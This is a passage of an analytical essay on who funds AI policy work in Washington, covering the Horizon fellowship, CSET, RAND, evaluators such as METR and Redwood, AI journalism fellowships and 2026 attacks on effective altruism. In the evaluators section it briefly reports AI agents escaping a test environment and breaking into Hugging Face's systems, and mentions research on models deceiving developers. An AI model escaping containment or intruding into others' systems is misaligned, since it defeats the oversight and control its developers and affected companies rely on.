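1. Selection: candidates answer written questions, supply references, go through interviews and do a short paid work test. They apply for Congress, the executive branch or think tanks. They need to know a technology well, but don't need any experience of policy.
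2. Training: from January to March they study part-time and online, learning how the federal government works and how to write memos. They finish with a weekend in Washington, where they meet dozens of people who work on technology policy.
3. Matching: in April and May they choose which offices to approach. Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Most get more than one offer.
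4. Placement: they work full-time for six or twelve months, with a possible second term. Horizon pays them, and the host directs and supervises all their work.
5. Later hiring: over 90% of alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government.

Horizon's junior fellows, who can go only to think tanks, get $78,000 a year. Fellows get $130,000, and senior fellows, a grade Horizon has just introduced, get at least $190,000. Everyone gets another $20,000 for benefits and professional development. In 2023 most fellows had a base salary of $105,000, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He didn't want to pay so much that the programme attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. The new senior grade is slightly at odds with that aim, since members of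 Congress have earned $174,000 since 2009.

When asked about its influence, Horizon usually answers that the host decides what a fellow works on. That is true of the fourth step, but Horizon controls the first two and helps with the third. A senator who turns down one Horizon candidate and takes another is therefore still choosing among people Horizon selected. Offices can also hire someone outside Horizon's pool, or nobody.

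The 90% figure also needs a comparison group. People who apply for a policy fellowship generally want a career in policy, and many would have found one without Horizon. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable review by an organisation that advises donors, reports that all the fellows interviewed said Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service. But Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the programme's effect on careers. Horizon could estimate that effect better by finding out what happened to applicants who narrowly missed a place.

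### Where Horizon's money comes from

In 2023 Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon was independent of Open Philanthropy, but didn't answer when asked how much of its current funding came from there. Tax filings now show where its 2022 income came from. That income was $11,937,990, according to Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which reproduces Horizon's filing with the donors' names withheld. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, compiled from donors' tax returns, lists $11,837,990 from Good Ventures, the private foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. The two grants add up to Horizon's 2022 income to the dollar, which is too exact a match to be a coincidence, although Grantable dates the larger grant to 2023.

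All of Horizon's money in its first year came from one couple's network. It spent only $222,005 that year and kept the rest. Its board had three members: Zwetsloot, his co-founder Joan Gass, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and was then a director of OpenAI.

The picture for 2024 is harder to read. Horizon's income was $13.1 million, and about $11.2 million of that came through three sponsors of donor-advised funds. These are charities that hold money for individual donors and pass it on when the donor recommends a grant. Public filings name the sponsor and leave out the donor. The largest of the three, the National Philanthropic Trust, gave $7.5 million and recorded the purpose of the grant simply as "HEALTH". Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Moskovitz and Tuna's share of Horizon's income has fallen or who has replaced them. (It would also be unwise to add up Grantable's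 whole list, because a $6.5 million grant that it dates to 2022 doesn't fit Horizon's accounts for that year.)

Horizon says it has many donors, who "span the ideological spectrum". Publicly named donors include the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, the Maurice Amado Foundation, which gave $25,000 over two years, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, which gave $75,000. The board has also become more varied, and Cause IQ lists Michael Kratsios, whom President Trump made his science adviser in 2025, as a member.

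The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked Zwetsloot whether Open Philanthropy's priorities biased the fellows. He replied that the relationship had been "really hands-off" from the beginning and that Horizon refuses money from anyone who seems to want to influence specific policy outcomes through the fellowship. That rule would exclude a company that admitted it hoped to block a particular bill, but it would allow the kind of donor Horizon's critics worry about, one who just wants more people in Washington to think about catastrophic risks.

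Horizon's savings may protect it from donor pressure better than its policy does. At the end of 2024 it had almost $20 million, enough for nearly four years of spending at that year's rate. An organisation with that much saved can risk annoying a donor, which many of the think tanks in the previous section could not.

### Which rules apply to fellows

Bordelon wrote in Politico that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits like Horizon pay the salaries of fellows on Capitol Hill or in the federal government. Lazzaro (2023) repeated this in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter that summarised Bordelon's findings. In 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* included much the same sentence.

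The statement is right about agencies but seems to be wrong about congressional offices. The Act allows temporary staff exchanges between federal agencies and state governments, universities and certain non-profits, normally for up to two years. Its definition of a federal agency covers the executive branch, the courts, and some bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. The government's personnel office can add similar agencies, but the text doesn't list the offices of senators and representatives or their committees. A reader who found the claim in three places might reasonably have thought it was confirmed, but at least one of the three took it from another.

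The House and Senate each have rules that cover fellows. Senate Rule 41 requires anyone from outside government who works full-time in a Senate office for more than 90 days in a year to agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. If an outside organization pays someone who works in a Senate office for more than four weeks, the supervisor must report the payer and the rate of pay to the Ethics Committee, and again every quarter. House ethics guidance also permits fellows with outside salaries, but it warns offices against giving them duties that benefit the sponsor, beyond broadening the fellow's knowledge.

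A criminal conflict-of-interest law bars fellows on loan to an agency under the 1970 Act from working on particular matters that affect their own finances or their employer's. Horizon has no obvious financial stake in how the Commerce Department regulates chips, and neither does a foundation that simply thinks the rules should be stricter. Because these laws are aimed at financial gain, they do little about people who care about a decision for other reasons.

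The 1969 limits on what private foundations may pay officials don't bind Horizon either, because it is a public charity, although it had little public support at first. The tax rules measure public support by counting each donor's gifts, with some exceptions, only up to 2% of a charity's total income. By that measure, less than 3% of Horizon's 2022 income came from the public. New charities have five years to raise that share, normally to a third.

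### Conflicts of interest and recusal

Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where the organisation funding them has specific policy interests. He said they also shouldn't draft legislation or educate lawmakers on topics where their backers could gain. Open Philanthropy's web page had advertised both activities as part of the job.

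Stretton described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, denied that the organisation, its funders or its grantees were out to make money, and said it also funded people who didn't share its worries about catastrophes. Zwetsloot said the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon did not direct fellows to particular offices.

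Levine's reply addresses only the financial half of the objection. Even if nobody involved stood to gain financially, Open Philanthropy would still have strong opinions about AI policy, and Stretton's rule would cover those too. (Moskovitz did have investments in the industry, which are discussed in the next section.)

The rule would forbid too much else. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation wants better health policy, so the medical professionals it sends to Congress could not work on health. Almost any funder of specialists has an interest in their speciality, which is usually why it funds them. A workable rule would be narrower and could keep fellows away from any bill that a major funder had lobbied on or publicly supported, and from choosing witnesses for hearings on it. But this would affect fellows funded by companies far more often than those funded by foundations, since companies lobby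 openly and private foundations are mostly barred from lobbying.

### Disclosure

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for less than Stretton did. He wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He thought the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to mask the programme's ties to Open Philanthropy and effective altruism. He compared it to the American Israel Public Affairs Committee paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a supposedly separate foundation.

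In reply, Levine stressed that Horizon was separate from Open Philanthropy. He said Horizon's founders had begun as consultants to the funder, but that even then Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement". That may be true of who read the applications, but it is less convincing about screening as a whole, because the 2022 document named Open Philanthropy and asked for people who shared its interests. Levine also declined to say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon fellows since the first grant.

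The secrecy was limited, although Lazzaro called the influence covert. Horizon listed its fellows and their hosts on its website, where Bordelon found many of them. Open Philanthropy's grant page names all fifteen fellows in the first group and their placements. A Senate aide could have quickly looked up who was paying a fellow in the same office.

The same aide would need much longer today. The Senate's reporting rule requires disclosure of the source of a fellow's pay, which is Horizon. To find out who funds Horizon, the aide would have to look up its tax filings, which omit donors' names, and then its donors' filings, which trace most of the 2024 money to a donor-advised fund. Congress could fix this by accepting fellows only from organisations that name every donor who supplies more than, say, 5% of their income, though some donors might stop giving. Offices would also learn more if each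 programme published its selection criteria, since the sentence Bordelon found in the 2022 document is more revealing than the size of any grant.

### A skewed agenda, or a larger one

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, worried instead that a focus on existential dangers would distract lawmakers from what AI was already doing, such as repeating human biases, spreading misinformation and weakening privacy. She also feared that licences would entrench the leading companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, thought that Congress might pay attention to AI only once, so what people told it first mattered a great deal.

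Horizon's defenders reply that its fellows don't all think alike. Zwetsloot mentioned fellows who worked on auditing AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa, and Russian biotechnology. One helped run the government's free COVID test programme. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism and some had published essays against its apocalyptic arguments. Heinrich's spokesperson said that the senator decides his own policy and that senior staff supervise his fellow.

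All this counts against the idea that fellows are a disciplined faction, but Raji's worry doesn't depend on that. Suppose ten people in Congress understand AI well, five working on catastrophic risks and five on present harms. Horizon adds ten more, seven on catastrophic risks and three on present harms. The share working on catastrophic risks rises from 50% to 60%, which shifts the agenda, but the number working on present harms also rises, from five to eight. Whether the change hurts work on present harms depends on how much attention lawmakers will give AI. If Congress will pass only one AI law, as Venkatasubramanian feared, the two groups are competing for it, and the shift hurts those working on present harms. If it will pass several, both groups may get more done than before.

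Horizon's best reply concerns the shortage of staff. Zwetsloot said that government offices would ideally have their own permanent experts, which they need partly to avoid being "overpowered by corporate lobbying", and that he hoped programmes like his would become unnecessary. That still looks a long way off. Irwin (2026) reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign* that in October 2026 no member of the House of Representatives appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI, though Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to become the first.

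Congress used to have a better source of expertise in the Office of Technology Assessment, set up in 1972, which wrote some 750 reports for congressional committees before Republicans abolished it in the 1990s. By the end it cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money, compared with the $5.2 million Horizon spent in 2024. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has built up a team of more than 100 people to do similar work. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a right-of-centre think tank, told Transformer that this was "better than nothing" but no substitute for the old office.

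Kosar thinks privately funded technology fellowships are broadly good, but he also asks why Congress relies on outsiders for expertise when it "can just hire it itself". That seems the right way to look at the shortage of expertise. The shortage explains why offices accept free specialists, and it is a good reason not to ban fellowships before a replacement exists, but it doesn't justify letting private donors decide which specialists are available.

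### Fellows with company money

Zwetsloot and Levine pointed out that other organisations also pay for technology fellows in Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs the oldest of these programmes and has been sending scientists to Capitol Hill since 1973. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia have supported its AI fellows there.

Stretton's phrase about the AI industry and its staffers fits this arrangement better than it fits Horizon. All five companies sell AI systems or the chips that run them, and one clause in a bill could be worth billions of dollars to one of them. But AAAS is an old institution with many other sources of income, and its five backers disagree among themselves. OpenAI's chief executive asked Congress for AI licences, while IBM argued against them, so no fellow could satisfy both companies on licensing. Horizon, by contrast,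 began with a single source of money and no backer with opposing views.

One TechCongress fellow, Lars Erik Schonander, came from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with its own donors and policy positions. He told Roll Call that it had felt odd to make policy recommendations without having worked on the Hill. He spent a year with the Senate Small Business Committee under Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, and helped write proposals to renew a multibillion-dollar research programme. Such a career is ordinary in Washington, and one can object to it on the same grounds as a Horizon placement.

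So the comparison is a fair answer to people who object only to Horizon, but not to Stretton or Skaggs, whose rules would apply to every programme. The programmes are also financially linked. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, another page based on tax data, lists grants from Horizon of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS. Horizon's supporters could call this generous, since the money helps organisations that compete with it to place fellows in the same offices. A critic would point out that one donor's money may now be reaching Congress through three differently named fellowships.

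### Export controls and licences

By late 2025, Horizon had placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, by the Washington Examiner's count. Fellows had also gone to the White House and the conservative Heritage Foundation. These placements make the programme hard to describe as partisan. But people in both parties worry about AI catastrophes, so the count can't show whether fellows go mainly to offices that share the original funder's concerns.

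The Examiner looked for influence on export controls, which restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Many effective altruists support these controls. Horizon's profiles described one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee as "supporting export controls" and another as researching them at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Both fellows got offers to stay in government.

These two cases prove very little. The Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls and the Foreign Affairs Committee oversees them, so their staff will deal with the subject whoever pays them. National security conservatives with no interest in effective altruism also want strict controls. The evidence would be stronger if a fellow had brought the idea to an office that had opposed it or never thought about it.

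The office of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, was hosting a Horizon fellow when it wrote letters with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, about Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. The Senate put it into its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final version that December. Banks's office didn't respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped. If the fellow did, this would be a good example of the legislative subsidy described earlier, in which an outsider's labour turns a senator's existing opinion into a bill.

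Support for stricter controls has since grown again, for reasons unrelated to fellows. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how a scandal at Nvidia fuelled a bipartisan push to tighten them in the 2026 defence bill. Anyone who later credits or blames Horizon for such a law will have to explain how much the scandal contributed.

In 2023, Politico's critics worried most about AI licensing. That September, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had announced a framework that would require companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI. It never became law. In 2025 the two senators introduced a different bill to have the Energy Department evaluate advanced systems. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House task force on AI, had by 2024 called licences "the wrong path". Young, one of the senators with a Horizon fellow,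 said that year that people who learned more about AI models tended to become more comfortable with the steps the government had already taken. In June 2026 Obernolte and a Democratic colleague were still circulating a draft framework for the most advanced models.

If Open Philanthropy's aim was to get Congress to require licences, it failed. The fellows may still have influenced what senators proposed, even though they couldn't get it passed. If Congress had required licences, it would have been hard to attribute that to the fellows. OpenAI's Sam Altman had publicly asked Congress for licences, which probably influenced Congress more than one fellow in Blumenthal's office did. The AI companies with ties to Open Philanthropy also disagreed about licences. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed them in June 2023 because they looked "like picking winners".

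### Comparing offices before and after

Nobody seems to have compared what congressional offices did before and after they took a Horizon fellow, though most of the information is public. A researcher could count each office's AI bills, letters and hearing witnesses in the two years before the fellow arrived and the two years after, and note how many focused on catastrophic risks.

A simple count would mislead, because nearly every office became more interested in AI after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Comparing offices that had fellows with similar offices that didn't, as Bleiberg and colleagues did with states and teacher evaluation, would remove that general trend. But the result could still exaggerate the fellows' effect, because an office that asks for an AI fellow has probably already decided to work on AI.

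Horizon could largely solve this last problem with its own records. Most of its fellows get several offers, so an office that gained a fellow can often be compared with one that the same fellow turned down. Both offices were interested in AI and wanted the same person. If the offices that gained fellows went on to introduce more bills about catastrophic risks, the fellows would be a likely reason. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, since fellows may prefer offices that already work on the subject, but it would be far better than anything available now.

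The study would also be small. With 15 offices in each group, and the number of bills typically varying by two from one office to the next, only a difference of about one and a half bills per office would be clearly distinguishable from chance. The study could easily miss a fellow's effect on the wording of one bill or on who testifies at one hearing. Adding the offices that wanted fellows from AAAS and TechCongress would help, and would show whether the source of funding matters. The next Horizon fellows will choose between offers in April and May 2027, a few months after control of both chambers passes to the Democrats. Many of the offices making those offers will therefore have new priorities, which would give the study an unusually clear starting point.

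## Funding of AI think tanks, evaluators and journalists

A Senate aide who wanted a second opinion on a Horizon fellow's advice could read a think tank report, the results of an outside test of an AI model, or press coverage. Critics say the same few donors pay for all of these. If they're right, agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it looks, for the same reason as with Halden's panel of five experts. Some critics add that much of the money comes from shares in Anthropic, a leading AI company, so the donors have a financial interest as well as strong opinions.

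### Georgetown's CSET

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank on technology and national security. CSET later announced a $42 million increase, while Open Philanthropy's records list $46.9 million, made up of $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August. CSET says the Hewlett Foundation gave it $5 million, so Open Philanthropy supplied about 95% of the money from the two foundations.

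Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the page for the first grant, is an unusually frank account of selective funding. It explains why Open Philanthropy chose CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny. He had run the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, which would have impressed almost any funder, but Open Philanthropy also believed he was "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies" and broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible.

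The same page is evidence against the idea of a long-planned campaign for regulation. Open Philanthropy worried that heavy government involvement in AI "could be premature and might be harmful at this time", and listed the chance that CSET would cause it as a risk of the grant. Anthropic wasn't founded until 2021, so the first $55 million can't have been meant to help it.

CSET became influential. Within about three years it had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports, and former employees worked at the National Security Council and in Congress. Matheny brought one of them, Ben Buchanan, into the Biden White House to work on AI. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes Buchanan's part in restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy that Anthropic later urged President Trump to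 keep. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, complained to federal agencies that such staff might be serving their organisations' funders.

Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but documents the Examiner obtained show that the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers, not Moskovitz, paid for his work. Buchanan said he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. The Examiner acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them.

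CSET says it has complete discretion over its research and recommendations. Its director, Dewey Murdick, said the long grants let researchers pursue important topics without worrying about short-term deliverables. This arrangement protects researchers from pressure, but funders can still choose which groups to support. Open Philanthropy kept funding CSET after Matheny left for the White House, although it had said his departure would make it reconsider its support.

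### RAND and President Biden's AI order

Matheny became chief executive of RAND, a much older think tank that does most of its work for the US government. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at his discretion. He put it into a training programme and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Politico reported another $10 million in May for work on biosecurity. RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday didn't dispute the total but said the money did not affect RAND's recommendations.

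Matheny got a further $10.5 million in October 2023 and later another $6 million, again to spend as he saw fit. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026), a copy of the funder's grant records, lists another $10 million in September 2025. The $15.5 million from spring 2023 was under 5% of RAND's annual income, so RAND could have done without it, though its new AI programmes might not have been able to.

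On 19 April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, sent a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, another philanthropic group. He wrote that it was "not a RAND report" and that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. Hiday said Alstott asked for this because the plan wasn't final. Alstott had worked out the plan by the month of the first gift, so the money probably didn't give him the idea. The secrecy is a better ground for complaint, because staffers were hearing from a RAND expert about a proposal that outside critics couldn't read.

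On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required companies to tell the government about their most powerful AI models and the results of safety tests. That December, Bordelon reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order. He cited a recording of an internal RAND meeting and an AI researcher who knew about the drafting. The reporting requirements were close to what Open Philanthropy wanted.

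Hiday confirmed that RAND staff, including Alstott, had taken part, and replied that RAND's job is to give policymakers research and recommendations. Matheny told employees that national security officials had asked for RAND's analysis of catastrophic risks.

Nobody disputes that RAND helped with the order, but there is disagreement over whether Open Philanthropy's money made a difference. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the Biden White House, and former colleagues there might well have called them without any grant. The leading AI companies had also already promised the White House that July to test their models and share information about risks. On the other hand, the order was long and technical, and the grants may have paid for staff who had time to help with it. In that case, the grants were a subsidy of the kind Hall and Deardorff describe. Early drafts showing who first proposed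 the reporting rules would help settle the matter. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Research groups and evaluators

The sums have since grown much larger. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving's head of AI grantmaking reports that the organization committed $168 million to AI safety and related work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects the total to exceed $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

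The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for research on keeping AI systems under control. Redwood Research, which studies how models might deceive their developers, is getting more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, is getting $68 million over three years. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million of it in October 2026, a third of the total and presumably the first year's share.

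Coefficient Giving has also made it easier to approve grants. A typical grant now needs active agreement from only one person besides the main investigator, and a new institute for mathematicians got an initial $10 million twelve days after the first conversation. Speed is valuable if powerful AI is arriving as fast as the funder thinks. But this process also means that a few people decide which groups grow and, as in Holman and Bruner's simulation, which methods newcomers learn.

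A group may have fewer independent sources of money than its list of funders suggests. FAR.AI, another safety research group, raised over $30 million in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and CSET among the principal supporters. Schmidt Sciences is a separate philanthropy, but CSET has depended mainly on Coefficient Giving.

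Redwood's work shows why the money matters. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that experimental AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Redwood and METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, published a 91-page independent investigation of the incident. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

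### Moskovitz's Anthropic shares

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first big funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. In 2023 he promised to put any returns back into philanthropy. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle. Tuna told Forbes India that this would "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They have no stake in OpenAI, though their foundation granted its non-profit $30 million in 2017.

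The exact value of the Anthropic shares doesn't seem to be public. Forbes estimated it at $500 million in mid-November 2025. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites a later Forbes estimate that the stake was at most 0.8% of the company, which investors valued at $965 billion in May 2026. At that valuation, the stake would be worth at most about $7.7 billion.

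The shares could be worth far less than $7.7 billion. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025, and its value has since risen about fivefold. If the $500 million estimate was right and was based on that valuation, the shares would now be worth about $2.6 billion. At Coefficient Giving's 2026 rate, $2.6 billion would pay for between two and three years of AI grants, and $7.7 billion would pay for more than seven.

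The transfer stops Moskovitz and Tuna from profiting personally, as long as the shares stay in charity. "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit," Moskovitz said in September 2026. But the foundation can still give away more money if Anthropic does well, and its grantees can hope to receive some of it. If a grantee proposed a rule that would halve Anthropic's value, the foundation would stand to lose almost $4 billion at the higher estimate. It might back the rule anyway, but outsiders would have to trust it to do so.

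Open Philanthropy spokesperson Mike Levine argued in 2023 that rules for the most powerful models would burden large companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and give smaller ones an advantage. Many AI experts thought the opposite, because large companies can more easily afford lawyers and paperwork. Which companies benefit probably depends on the rule. A requirement to report safety tests might cost Anthropic very little, while a limit on how fast companies can develop AI might cost it a great deal.

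Selling the shares would remove the financial interest but not the personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Luke Muehlhauser, who managed Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants and had investigated the first CSET grant, sat on Anthropic's board in 2023. Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. That addresses a charge of profiteering, but as a board member Muehlhauser still had a duty to the company.

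### Is METR on Anthropic's payroll?

In a post on X on 14 September 2026 that drew nearly 5 million views, the writer Kevin Bass (2026) argued that Anthropic's rising share price funds METR through Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, and that METR therefore can't harm Anthropic without risking its own funding. "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll," he wrote. Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for limits on the pace of AI development and proposed giving outside evaluators access like that of employees.

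Bass's text mentions no grant from Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving to METR, and neither is on METR's own list of supporters, which includes the Audacious Project (an initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts and many others. METR now refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies, though its founder, Beth Barnes, earlier wrote that it would accept some, within limits. The companies still give METR free use of their models.

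The payroll claim is therefore wrong as stated, but METR has an indirect link to an Anthropic investor. METR lists money recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is associated with Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who led Anthropic's 2021 funding round. It also receives money from pooled funds, and outsiders can't identify the original donors from METR's list. METR raised about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026, and knowing each donor's share would be more informative than knowing their names.

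Bass also wrote that the Anthropic shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. The foundation's latest available tax filing shows assets of $10.1 billion. If that total includes $500 million of Anthropic shares, and those shares have since risen to $7.7 billion while the other assets kept the same value, the shares would make up about 45% of the portfolio. If they have risen to $2.6 billion instead, they would make up about 21%.

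METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's work. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR also thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk, and that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it.

A loyal employee would have been unlikely to publish that. But Bass also says that the network profits from alarm, so both praise and criticism can be read as confirming his theory, as they can with the hegemony thesis. A better test would be whether METR's reviews are more lenient toward Anthropic than toward other companies with similar faults.

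The concern about Redwood is more concrete than the one about METR. Coefficient Giving funds much of Redwood's work, and Redwood helped investigate OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. But OpenAI itself brought Redwood in and had strong reason to avoid a biased investigator.

### Reporters with outside salaries

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters to spend time at news organisations such as Bloomberg, Time, the Guardian and NBC News. It had 7 fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025. An early Open Philanthropy grant of $575,000 to the charity Training for Good supported the fellowship as part of an effort to expand the community focused on global catastrophic risks. Tarbell names Open Philanthropy as its largest donor.

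The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed what the 2025 fellows had published. They often wrote about AI safety and regulation, and many of their stories were negative. But the Examiner's examples include biased models, deepfakes, chatbots that might encourage self-harm, and the energy that data centres use. Two years earlier, Raji and other critics had complained that Open Philanthropy was drawing attention away from these same present harms, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that it was promoting coverage of them.

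The review also had no comparison group. Reporters without Tarbell salaries write many negative stories about AI, and the Examiner itself mentions research showing that negative headlines attract more readers. The review would need to compare the fellows' stories with those of other technology reporters in the same newsrooms.

Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, said that fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy. When NBC's Tarbell fellow wrote about OpenAI's legal tactics against critics, including the Future of Life Institute, NBC disclosed that the institute was one of Tarbell's funders.

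Tarbell also publishes Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving as its main funder and says that its editors keep their editorial independence. Having a single main funder gives any publication a reason for caution. Transformer's coverage of Coefficient Giving would be a fair test of that independence.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

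In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, claimed that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI (Fortune 2025). He named Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried as its backers, and cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has traced much of the money behind hundreds of groups to a small circle of donors. Coefficient Giving's own figures confirm that the funding is concentrated. But Bankman-Fried's company had collapsed three years earlier, so he can't have been paying for the campaign Sacks described.

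The attacks multiplied after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and warned that the company and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Forlini notes that the administration wants to prevent AI regulation because it fears regulation would help China and hurt the stock market. The White House also accused effective altruists in a memo of preferring "shrimp over families", according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

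Fox News followed on 15 September with *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026), which attributes the charge of a "coordinated" campaign to critics and mentions a $1 billion AI push by Coefficient Giving. The figure matches the funder's own announcement. Two days later, Crozier wrote in the Washington Examiner that "allies" of Anthropic were backing groups that warn about AI. That wording is more defensible than Bass's because it distinguishes the company from its investors.

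The most detailed version came from the Stanford Review, a student newspaper. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleges a premeditated effort that ran from the Hugging Face incident to Amodei's essay and included an open letter, the METR and Redwood investigation, and Coxon's resignation. The Review published no replies from the people it accused.

Parts of this critique are well supported. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation, so someone had arranged it beforehand. Professional advocates reposted the announcement within 15 minutes. Coefficient Giving funds many of the organisations involved, including the Forecasting Research Institute, for which Open Philanthropy listed a $10.1 million grant.

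But arranging an interview and asking friends to repost it is ordinary publicity. The campaign also began with a real break-in, which OpenAI disclosed, and no evidence connects the break-in to effective altruists. Much of the rest is about who had an account on the movement's online forum, who shared a flat and who once dated whom. These ties may explain how people heard of one another's plans, but they aren't financial.

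Some of the alleged links are wrong or unsupported. The Stanford Review says that Tallinn currently leads the Future of Life Institute, but the institute's president is Max Tegmark, as even Dossier's equally hostile *The Missionaries of AI Doom* makes clear. *Follow the Power*, an amuse on X essay defending Sacks, points out that someone from the AI Policy Network reposted Coxon's thread, then lists a $1.6 million grant to the AI Policy Institute without showing how the two bodies are connected. The essay concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post.

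The movement's leaders mostly answered by denying that anyone directs it. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs the donation charity Giving What We Can, said it was good that effective altruism has no leader. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism thought the movement should better explain its strange ideas, which people sometimes misunderstood. Neither answer addresses the concentration of money, because a movement without a leader can still depend on one large foundation for most of its salaries.

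### Worry among people the funder doesn't pay

If Coefficient Giving had created the concern about AI catastrophe, that concern should be rare among people it doesn't fund, but such people are harder to find than its grant list suggests. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors, describes a community whose recruitment and knowledge production reinforce each other. It examines the community's online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations.

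An engineer who has never had a grant may therefore have picked up the community's ideas from a forum or careers adviser that the funder paid for. Ahmed and co-authors give a convincing account of how the ideas spread, but their method can't show how many people would have worried anyway, or whether the worry is justified.

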